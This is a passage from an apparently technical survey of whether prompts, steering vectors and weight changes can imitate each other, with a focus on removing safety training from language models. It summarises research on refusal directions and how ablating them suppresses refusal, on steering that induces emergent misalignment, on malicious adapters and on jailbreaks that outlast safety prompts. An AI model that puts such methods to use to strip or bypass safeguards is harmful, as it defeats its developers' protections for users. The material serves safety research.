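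In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these networks. They retrained Doc-to-LoRA and a rival, *SHINE* (2026), on the same data as their own system, CLIK, with the same 4-billion-parameter model and adapter size. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| | SQuAD | HotpotQA (combines several facts) |
|---|---|---|
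| Model with the passage in its prompt | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| CLIK adapter | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| SHINE adapter | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| Model with neither | 15.1 | 20.7 |

Much of Doc-to-LoRA's low score on SQuAD comes from extra words in its answers. They contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, not far below the 90% the model reached when it could see the passage. But only 20% of the words it produced were in the reference answers, compared with 67% when it could see the passage, although the prompt asked for only the answer. CLIK did better, at 39%. Doc-to-LoRA's adapter had stored most of the content but weakened the model's ability to follow an instruction. Zhong and colleagues point out that none of the training questions included an instruction about format, which puts the adapters at a disadvantage in this test.

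The method also works on much larger models. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generate adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. To test how well the model could reproduce a document from its adapter, they supplied the correct preceding text at each step and measured how often the model's top-ranked next token was correct. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, it was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the original model without an adapter.

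The adapter's rank grows by 16 for every 512 tokens in the document and reaches 144 at 4,096 tokens, the longest document length used in training. At 8,192 tokens the adapter was hardly better than no adapter, and at 16,384 accuracy fell to between 22% and 25%, far below the original model's. Reproducing a text is also easier than using it, and Devine and colleagues leave question answering to later work.

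An adapter from such a network differs from the one that fine-tuning would have found. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Merger* that generated adapters concentrate their effect in fewer directions and are much more alike across documents. Fine-tuned adapters for different documents are nearly at right angles to each other. Two weight changes can therefore make a model answer similar questions and still differ in their other effects on it.

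### Persistence

A prompt affects only the conversations that include it, and its influence can fade before a conversation ends. Lowet and Kurzeja placed a safety prompt at the start of the context and inserted harmless text between it and a jailbreak. As they added more text, the protection weakened until the model resisted fewer attacks than it did with no safety prompt.

They compared this with small adapters and steering vectors trained on about 18,000 synthetic documents that illustrate the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The adapters and vectors act on every token, and their protection held at every length tested. The best versions raised the share of multi-turn attacks that the model resisted by about 30 percentage points. They also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and lowered its scores in coding and tool use.

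Safety instructions are a natural candidate for conversion, since developers want them to apply all the time. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained a network that turns written safety policies into an adapter. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe answers 80.0% of the time on its own, 93.6% with the policies in its prompt and 97.6% with the adapter. The adapter can outperform the prompt because the network's training rewarded safe answers as well as imitation. Whoever controls the network can also switch a policy off, which usually makes answers in that category less safe.

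Safeguards converted in this way are still open to attack. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), models trained on a safety guideline kept much of its benefit after it was removed from the prompt. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 24 to 26 percentage points less often, but between 28% and 58% of them still worked against the best versions.

Harmful weight changes persist in the same way, and an adapter leaves nothing in the context for a filter to catch. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that malicious adapters can spread quickly and that hidden behaviour is hard to find by inspecting their weights. As with other fine-tuning, an adapter can be harmful without anyone intending it. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) added adapters for specialist subjects to seven base models, which have no safety training of their own. Attacks succeeded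 1.4% of the time when the adapter's training data included safety examples, and 69.8% of the time when the data covered only the subject.

Installing a static patch requires access to the weights, so someone who can only write prompts gains nothing from these methods. Someone who has the weights could turn a successful jailbreak into a permanent change, but the conversion might lose the jailbreak's effect, and fine-tuning on harmful examples already works well. These methods also convert prompts into weight changes, while the argument from premises (1) and (2) requires the reverse, converting a weight change that removes safety training into a prompt with the same effect.

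## Adding to activations compared with changing weights

A prompt affects an answer by shifting the model's activations, so a prompt can imitate a weight change that removes safety training only if a shift in activations can imitate that change. A shift in activations can match a weight change exactly in three cases.

### Three exact matches

The simplest case is activation addition. If a layer computes Wx + b, adding a steering vector v to its output gives

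(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v),

which is what the layer would compute with b + v in place of b. Steering the residual stream after a block therefore has the same effect as adding v to b₂, the fixed vector at the end of the block's MLP. Llama has no b₂, but whoever runs the model can add one. The match holds only if the steering applies to every token. If someone steers the model while it reads a question and then stops, no fixed b₂ has the same effect, because b₂ also acts on every token of the answer.

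Removing a direction from the activations also has an exact counterpart in the weights. Let r be a vector of length one. The part of a vector y that lies along r is (r · y) r, and subtracting it leaves

y − (r · y) r = (I − rrᵀ) y,

where I is the identity matrix. Because the residual stream is a running total, removing r from it is the same as removing r from each contribution. If a matrix W writes one of those contributions, the corresponding weight change is

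(I − rrᵀ) W = W − r (rᵀW),

which differs from W by a matrix of rank one. With r = (0, 1) and W = diag(2, 1), the new matrix is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. It turns (1, 2) into (2, 0), where the old one gave (2, 2). For the two operations to match across a whole model, the removal has to cover every layer and token, and the weight change has to cover everything that writes to the stream. Nothing after the matrix may rescale the entries separately, as Gemma's trainable scale does.

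The third case is the rank-one weight change familiar from LoRA:

(W + baᵀ) x = Wx + (a · x) b.

A rank-one weight change baᵀ steers along b with strength a·x, which depends on the input x. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the change adds (0, 2) to the output for input (1, 0), (0, 6) for (3, 0), and nothing for (0, 1). A rank-one change can therefore leave the output unchanged for most inputs and alter it strongly for a few, while a constant steering vector adds the same amount for every input. A rank-8 LoRA correction adds at most eight such vectors, each with its own strength.

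### An approximate match with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes matrices on both sides of the MLP's nonlinearity, and then the algebra is no longer exact. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small changes of both kinds in a gated MLP, the design in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here h is the MLP's input vector, φ is the nonlinearity, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_g and W_u are the input matrices, and W_d is the output matrix.

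Suppose first that someone steers by shifting h to h + Δh. To first order, the output changes by

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. "First order" means that the formula omits terms that shrink with the square of the change, so halving the shift cuts the error to about a quarter. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices and leaves h alone, the output changes by

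(ΔW_d) m + W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ].

The brackets in the two formulas have the same form, except that the steering formula has W_g Δh where the weight-change formula has ΔW_g h, and likewise for W_u. The weight-change formula also has the term (ΔW_d) m, which comes from the change to the output matrix and has no counterpart in the steering formula.

The brackets have the same form, but they agree term by term only if a single Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. These are far more equations than Δh has entries, so most weight changes have no such Δh. Even when one exists, it usually depends on the input. In a toy MLP where every vector and matrix is a single number, all three weights are 1 and φ(z) = z, the output is h². Raising both input weights to 1.1 changes the output for h = 1 from 1 to 1.21, and so does shifting h by 0.1. For h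 = 2, the new weights give 4.84 but the same shift gives 4.41, and matching the new weights takes a shift of 0.2.

The leftover term is easier to supply after the MLP, because (ΔW_d) m is a vector added to the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues steer after the whole block, once the residual connection has added the MLP's output to the stream. The placement matters because, at every layer, a small trained network with a rank of 8 computes the shift from the activations at that point. After the block, these include what attention and the residual connection contributed as well as the MLP's output, which is all the network could use after the MLP. A fixed vector would have the same effect in either place, since both feed the same sum.

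If W_d were zero, the MLP would return zero for every token. A shift computed from that output would then be the same for every token, but a shift computed after the block could still vary. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's, which suggests that steering after the MLP misses much of fine-tuning's effect. However, size is only a rough guide to how much of that effect passes through each part.

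Adila and colleagues tested this on four models with one to eight billion parameters and six sets of questions, most of them on reasoning and mathematics. Averaged over the six sets, steering after the block scored within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA trained roughly ten times as many parameters as steering and scored 2.2 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning on the two smallest models. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, and steering scored 0.9 points below it.

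These scores overstate how well ordinary activation addition works, because the trained network is closer to a LoRA correction than to a steering vector. When Adila and colleagues trained a single fixed vector for each layer, the gap to full fine-tuning grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points, which is still small for such a simple change. But they did not look closely at side effects, and models with the same test accuracy can behave differently elsewhere.

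They also prove that fine-tuning and linear steering can each express functions that the other can't. Their proof simplifies a block to x + W₂F(x), where F(x) stands for the MLP's features just before its output matrix, and keeps F fixed. Fine-tuning W₂ changes how the block uses F(x) but can't change x. Linear steering after the block multiplies x and W₂F(x) by the same matrix, so it can't transform them differently.

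In one dimension, let W₂ = 1 and let F(x) be x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The block turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −1. Doubling W₂ changes the first output to 3 and leaves the second at −1. Steering can't do this, because it multiplies both outputs by the same number. Steering can double the outputs to 4 and −2, but changing W₂ can't, because F(−1) is zero and the second output stays at −1. This example changes only W₂, whereas real fine-tuning also changes F and the later blocks, which might let it match the effect of steering.

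Training activation additions and weight changes together can produce functions that neither can produce alone, though the measured gains were modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 3 4B scored 38.8% with both and 38.3% with a slightly larger LoRA correction alone. The combined training constrained the two to act in directions at right angles to each other, because without that constraint they tended to learn the same thing.

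### How the effect changes with strength

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula. A layer that normally returns Wx + b returns

(W + s₁ΔW) x + (b + s₂Δb),

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of the change. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the methods compare as follows at strength one.

| Method | What it adds to the layer's output | Numbers needed |
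|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Δb | 4,096 |
| LoRA at rank 8 | BAx | 65,536 |
| Fine-tuning the whole layer | ΔWx + Δb | 16,781,312 |

The formula shows that every weight change acts by shifting activations. The methods' effects could still differ, because the shift ΔWx can be a different vector for every input. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the effects of all three methods at varying strengths, applying each to one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one of Qwen 2.5 7B. The targets included psychopathic answers to a personality test, power-seeking, and ten everyday concepts.

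Each question has two answers, A₊ with the target trait and A₋ with its opposite. Preference is log(P(A₊)/P(A₋)), the log-odds that the model favours the trait. Utility is log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the sum of the two probabilities. Utility is high when the model gives most of its probability to these two sensible answers, regardless of which it favours.

All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose almost in a straight line at low strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The straight part agrees with an earlier Bayesian account, in which context and steering both shift the odds a model assigns to a concept.

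Xu and colleagues explain the curves by supposing that a model handles activations well only near the region familiar from training, and that a strong push moves activations out of that region. Formulas based on this idea fitted the measurements closely, with an R² (the share of variation explained) mostly above 0.95. The close fit is limited support for the explanation, because the curves are smooth and the formula for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers.

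How the vector was obtained mattered more than whether to add a vector or change weights. On the personality test, Gemma picked the target answer 50% of the time when unaltered and 53% with a vector made by averaging activation differences. A trained vector of the same size raised this to at least 97%, close to the 99% or more that LoRA reached by changing weights. So if an averaged vector fails to produce a behaviour, that is poor evidence that steering can't produce it. The experiments did little to test safety training.

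### Refusal and a single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the residual stream that refusal largely depended on. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. General abilities changed little. The direction can also be removed by making a rank-one change to the matrices that write to the stream, so someone who can alter activations and someone who can edit weights can produce the same loss of refusal. After the weights are edited, the loss persists without further intervention.

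*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) later found cones of directions that control refusal, not just one direction. A cone here contains every linear combination of a few basis vectors with coefficients of zero or more. The cones had up to five dimensions in every model tested.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories, including refusals of help with crime, hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B's activations made it refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction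 mostly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it had no body.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing one category's direction made Gemma stop refusing at most 14% of the requests it had refused before, while removing a direction computed from all the categories together raised this to 81%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were at most 39% and about 70%. Joad and colleagues infer that a shared core of features drives refusal, with further features for particular subjects and styles. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports a dominant direction common to refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge.

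A model can lose the ability to refuse and still recognise harm. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model's activations still represented the request as harmful. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, similarly found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B cut refusals from 25% to zero on the test set but hardly changed the model's moral judgements. That direction had only a weak precursor before post-training (cosine 0.155), so post-training had mostly built it. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, could lead it either to refuse or to comply.

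Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps become part of their context. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the written steps from that of the activations in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the unaltered model refused.

| Steering against refusal | Reasoning in the context | Requests answered |
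|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten by the model under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered model | 48% |

The original reasoning counteracted the steering, since removing it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. Reasoning produced under steering instead preserved about half of the steering's effect even after the activations returned to normal, so in this model text alone could reproduce much of the effect of an activation change. But the model had to be steered to produce that text, and the experiment covers only one model.

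### Misbehaviour copied from a fine-tuned model

Steering can also reproduce a much broader change than refusal, one that normally comes from fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could transfer this effect to a model without the bad training.

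They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and recorded how each model's activations differed from the original's on the same prompts. They averaged the differences into steering vectors and added these to the original models' activations. They tested on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). The score is the share of all answers that were coherent and harmful by the test's own standard. Each cell below gives the StrongREJECT score first and the HEx-PHI score second.

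| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.5% / 34.0% |

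Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons, but the doses were unequal because the steering vectors were longer than the differences that fine-tuning had produced. In a separate test of steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37.4%, then fell to zero at the highest setting. That fall did not mean the model was safe again, since only four of its 313 answers were still coherent. This was a more drastic form of the loss of utility that Xu and colleagues measured.

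In a control, steering with vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful answers on either test, and nearly every answer was coherent. So adding an arbitrary vector of this kind is not enough to produce harmful answers, and the insecure examples mattered. Yet the model fine-tuned on secure code did give harmful answers, 9.9% of the time on one test and 15.0% on the other. Its steering vectors did not reproduce that loss of safety, so an averaged difference in activations can miss effects of the full weight change.

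A steering vector can transfer the broad harm from fine-tuning while losing much of the narrow habit that the training taught. When the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers on StrongREJECT, it often added code that nobody had asked for, and it scored 40 out of 100 for this. The steered model scored 11.

Cao and colleagues measured compliance with openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues had mainly studied bad answers to open-ended questions, and their models could still refuse direct requests for harm. The new result is therefore better evidence that steering can undo refusal across many subjects than that it fully reproduces emergent misalignment. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the harm from steering spreads beyond its original subject, which Cao and colleagues attribute partly to differences in how researchers built the vectors. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025)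 had already shown that changing weights with a single rank-one LoRA correction can cause emergent misalignment.

Some steering weakens safeguards unintentionally. Cao and colleagues cite work in which steering with random vectors made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also cite work in which vectors meant to enforce an output format or reduce needless refusals made jailbreaks more successful. They recommend testing a deployed model together with any steering applied to it, because the model may pass when tested without it.

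## What changing the weights can do that prompting cannot

Premises (1) and (2) can both be true without any context removing safety training. Under premise (1), every context has a matching weight change, and under premise (2), some weight changes remove safety training. Neither premise guarantees that any of the weight changes that remove safety training match a context. Similarly, if every guest in a hotel has a room and some rooms have a sea view, it is still possible that no guest has a room with a sea view.

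Write f_W(C, x) for the output of a model with weights W on token x after context C. The token-patch theorem has the form

for every C and x, there is a ΔW such that f_{W+ΔW}(x) = f_W(C, x).

Turning harmful weight changes into prompts would require something different:

for every ΔW, there is a C such that f_W(C, x) = f_{W+ΔW}(x) for every x.

The second statement starts from the weight change and requires a context that works for every input, whereas the patch in the first statement has to work for only one input.

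A small model shows that both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. In the two-dimensional block with W = diag(2, 1), let (1, 0) be the vector for a harmful request. The model refuses if the first entry of the product is positive and complies if it is negative. Suppose contexts can shift only the second entry, moving the vector to (1, c) for some number c. The product is then (2, c), so the model refuses in every context.

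Premise (1) is true of this model because the patch [[0, 0], [c, 0]] reproduces each context's effect exactly. Premise (2) is also true because adding the rank-one matrix [[−4, 0], [0, 0]] changes the product to (−2, 0) and makes the model comply, which no context can do.

Jailbreaks work on real models, so contexts can evidently shift those models' activations in harmful directions, but the theorem is not evidence of this.

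### When tamper resistance would protect against prompts

The theorem does let us infer some resistance to prompts from resistance to weight changes. Suppose a model stays safe under every weight change up to some size. If all of a context's patches are within that size, the model's next token in that context is the same as under one of those weight changes, so that token is safe too.

For this to work, the patch should replace only the adversarial part of the context and leave the request and the answer so far in place. If it replaces the whole text, the patched model reads only a single token, perhaps a question mark, and it makes little sense to ask whether its reply is safe.

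The model also has to choose a safe next token after every possible partial answer. Each token needs its own patch, so an answer given in an adversarial context corresponds to a series of differently altered models that each add one token. Suppose one altered model begins with "Sure" and then refuses, while another begins with a refusal but would continue a harmful answer that had already started. Each is safe if it writes the whole answer, but the answer is harmful if the first writes the opening and the second writes the rest.

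Finally, the guarantee must cover patches as large as those that contexts produce. The smallest patch to W has size ‖Wδ‖ / ‖A(x)‖, so it tends to grow as a context moves a token's vector further relative to the vector's length. In the earlier example, the two tokens' patches had sizes 2 and 6, so a guarantee up to size 3 would cover only the first. For a full model, the guarantee must cover the patches at all blocks together, including the added vectors.

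A guarantee of this kind can cover only weight changes smaller than the distance that safety training moved the weights. Reversing safety training is itself a weight change of that size, and it restores the pretrained model, which readily continues harmful text. Neither Dherin and colleagues nor Goldwaser and colleagues measured whether the patches that correspond to adversarial contexts are small enough to be covered.

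Actual tamper-resistance training provides no such guarantee at any size. Tamirisa and colleagues' method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to stay safe after them. The simulated attacks are a sample of possible fine-tuning runs, each with particular data and settings. A single 4096 by 4096 matrix can change in 16.8 million independent directions, and the simulated runs cover few of them. Token patches don't come from fine-tuning at all, so nothing in the training makes the model safe under them.

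### What a prefix leaves unchanged in attention

Showing that prompts can imitate the weight changes that remove safety training could still repair the original argument. Several results limit what prompts can imitate. Most of them concern soft prompts, vectors placed before the input that can take any values, not just those of real tokens. Prefix-tuning also sets the vectors at those positions in every later layer. Any text prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so a text prompt placed before the input can't do anything a prefix can't.

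Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does to a single attention head. Suppose that a token gives the other tokens shares a₁, a₂ and so on, and that a prefix of one vector s then attracts a share α. Because the shares must add up to one, each of the others becomes (1 − α)aⱼ. If t was the head's output without the prefix, the new output is

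(1 − α) t + α W_V s,

where W_V is the matrix that produces values. If a token gave 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that attracts half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%. The ratio is still three to two. Fine-tuning can reverse it by changing the query and key matrices, but a prefix can only scale down the old output and add something in the direction W_V s. A longer prefix offers more directions to add, and still leaves the ratio alone.

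Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning got it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a trained one-vector prefix scored 0%. They trained another model on four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to perform. A prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix produced 93% accuracy on a new task that combined two of them, sorting and then adding one.

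Prefixes failed when the new task required a different skill, replacing each number with a count of how often it occurred. A rank-one LoRA correction to the MLPs of a four-layer model reached 92% on this task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can't give a model new adversarial behaviours, a claim they later softened to "might be unable". On their account, jailbreaks succeed because safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them. If so, the limits on what prefixes can do offer little protection, since a jailbreak only has to select something the model can already do.

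The result about attention is exact only if the vectors entering a layer are the same with and without the prefix, as they are in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues showed that what a prefix adds in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. They attribute prefix-tuning's poor performance instead to a tradeoff that also appears in the formula above, where the prefix has little effect if α is small and the input has little effect if α is large.

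They built an alternative that adds the prefix's contribution outside the softmax, where it doesn't compete with the input. On average across six settings, it scored 29.4 percentage points higher than prefix-tuning. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the new method also replaces the prefix with a trainable matrix, which makes it closer to a weight change.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

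In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved a stricter limit for one-layer transformers. Under mild conditions on the weights, there are two training examples for which no soft prompt of any length can fit both.

Both examples end in the same token and differ only in the token before it. The last token therefore has the same query in both, and a prompt of any length pulls attention's output towards the same vector p. Suppose that, without a prompt, attention returns (1, 0, 0) in the first example and (0, 1, 0) in the second, while the correct answers require (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). If the prompt receives shares α₁ and α₂ of the attention, the third entries of the two outputs are α₁p₃ and α₂p₃, where p₃ is the third entry of p. Both shares are positive, so p₃ would have to be positive for the first example and negative for the second, which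 is impossible.

Changing the MLP avoids this conflict because the MLP receives a different vector in each example, and new weights can give each vector its own output. In experiments with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length. Fine-tuning the MLP brought the error almost to zero, and so did a rank-two LoRA correction.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues extended the analysis to deeper models only under restrictions on the weights and on the size of the prompt's vectors. Even for one layer, the result has limited relevance to refusal. A prompt can't fit their two examples because the examples need pushes in opposite directions. Removing refusal, however, may need only the same push for every harmful request, as Arditi and colleagues' experiments with a single direction suggest, and a prompt's fixed push is suited to that.

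### Tasks that pretraining did not cover

Another limit comes from treating a prompt as evidence. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, consider a model that has learned to predict text from many possible tasks, where a task is a particular way of generating sequences. An ideal predictor weighs the tasks by how well they explain the context:

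P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | task, context) P(task | context),

with the sum running over all tasks in pretraining. A prompt changes how probable each task is. It can't change what the model would predict if it were certain of the task, or add a task that was not in the sum, whereas training the weights can do both.

If the target is a single task with nonzero probability under the pretraining distribution, a long enough text prompt can make the ideal predictor assign that task a probability close to 1. According to Genewein and colleagues, prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of several tasks or requires behaviour unlike any that pretraining covered.

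They tested the theory on small networks trained to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads ranged from 0 to 1. When the target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal. None of the 64 possible text prompts of six flips did. When the target was an equal mixture of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, no prefix of any kind made the predictions optimal. Lengthening the prefix from six vectors to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the optimum in the transformer.

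A text prompt cannot make the pretrained predictor match the mixture. Under the mixture, the probability of heads is 68% after one head, almost exactly 80% after ten heads in a row, and almost exactly 20% after ten tails in a row, because ten identical flips make it almost certain which kind of coin it is. The pretrained predictor follows Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of heads and one to the number of tails, so it predicts 67%, 92% and 8%. A text prompt can only add to these counts, and no additions produce all three right answers. For example, adding two heads and two tails changes the predictions to 57%, 81% and 19%, while adding nine heads and four tails changes them to 69%, 80% and 40%.

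This theory doesn't have to hold for soft prompts, because their vectors don't correspond to real flips. Soft prompts could even make an untrained transformer predict coin flips quite well. So when a soft prompt fails, as on the two-coin mixture, the failure is an experimental finding about these small networks, not a consequence of the Bayesian argument.

For safety, the positive result matters more than the limits. Pretraining data contain plenty of harmful text, so complying with a harmful request isn't a new task for a language model. A prompt could get an ideal predictor to comply again unless safety training had reduced the probability of complying to zero.

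### Transformers built to obey their prompts

Other theorems appear to show that prompts have no limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove a universality theorem, in the same paper as their two impossible examples.

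These results are compatible with the limits because a universality theorem only shows that there is some transformer that can be prompted to compute any function. The researchers get to choose that transformer, and they choose weights that make it easy to control. The limits apply to a transformer whose weights are already fixed, which may not be one that can be prompted to compute any function.

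In Petrov and colleagues' construction, each prefix vector stores a point on the sphere and the desired output near that point. Attention gives the most weight to the stored points nearest the input, so the prefix works as a lookup table. The prefix length they prove is sufficient grows as 1/ε to the power 4m² + 14m + 10, where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. For m = 8, the smallest dimension their theorem covers, the power is 378, so halving the error multiplies this length by more than 10¹¹³. A much shorter prefix may be enough, because the proof gives only an upper bound on the length needed.

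*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that prompt tuning is universal for transformers with a single layer and a single head. It also proves a lower bound on the number of soft-prompt tokens needed to memorise data, and this bound grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports that one earlier construction needs a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two small input-output pairs.

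Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that soft prompts can make one attention layer approximate a wide class of smooth functions, even when its weights are random rather than specially chosen. The prompts make attention behave like kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points. This requires some combination of longer prompts, larger prompt vectors and a wider network.

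This weakens the objection that universality depends on contrived weights, but it doesn't apply to someone who can only enter text. A soft prompt requires access to the vectors that enter the model, which can be as large as the construction requires, while a text prompt can only use the fixed vectors in the model's vocabulary.

### Which answers a text prompt can reach

Control theory studies which states someone can drive a system into by choosing its inputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. Given a fixed text x₀, the reachable set R_k(x₀) contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can make the model produce after x₀.

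For a single layer of attention, they prove a condition under which an output is unreachable. Take the layer's output without the prompt, and let e be the length of the part at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel that part. With k prompt tokens it can cancel at most kγ, where γ depends on the weights, the fixed text and the largest vector a prompt token can have. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

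e > kγ.

If e is 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work. A longer prompt might, because the bound loosens in proportion to the prompt's length. The theorem can show that an output is unreachable but not that it is reachable, and it applies to only one layer.

The experiments, by contrast, give evidence of what prompting can do, because finding a prompt that produces an output proves that the output is reachable. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make three models from 2023 produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia.

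| Target token | Share reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | At least 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the likelihood ranking | 46% in Falcon-7B |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. So a prompt may be able to bring out an answer even if its initial probability is low. The search may have missed prompts that work, so the true shares could be higher. But each target was a single token, and a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

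For longer answers, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that text prompts can't make any fixed transformer give every possible set of answers to certain sets of questions if the prompt's length grows no faster than some power of the answers' length.

A prompt's influence is limited because, in a transformer with fixed weights, each token's share of attention shrinks as the text grows. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little influence on the later parts of the answer. If the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, the question has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. In some transformers, a prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems.

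Yu and colleagues prove these effects for sufficiently long texts, and the length required depends on the model. Their theorem about short prompts also does not rule out jailbreaks. It concerns the average probability of each token when the model is given the correct answer up to that point. A short prompt might turn a refusal into a complete harmful answer by changing only the first few words, which would hardly affect this average.

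They also proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. The result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses transformers designed to encode hard logic puzzles, so it doesn't imply that jailbreaks are hard to find in ordinary models. Bhargava and colleagues' searches, for example, had high success rates.

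### Counting prompts and weight changes

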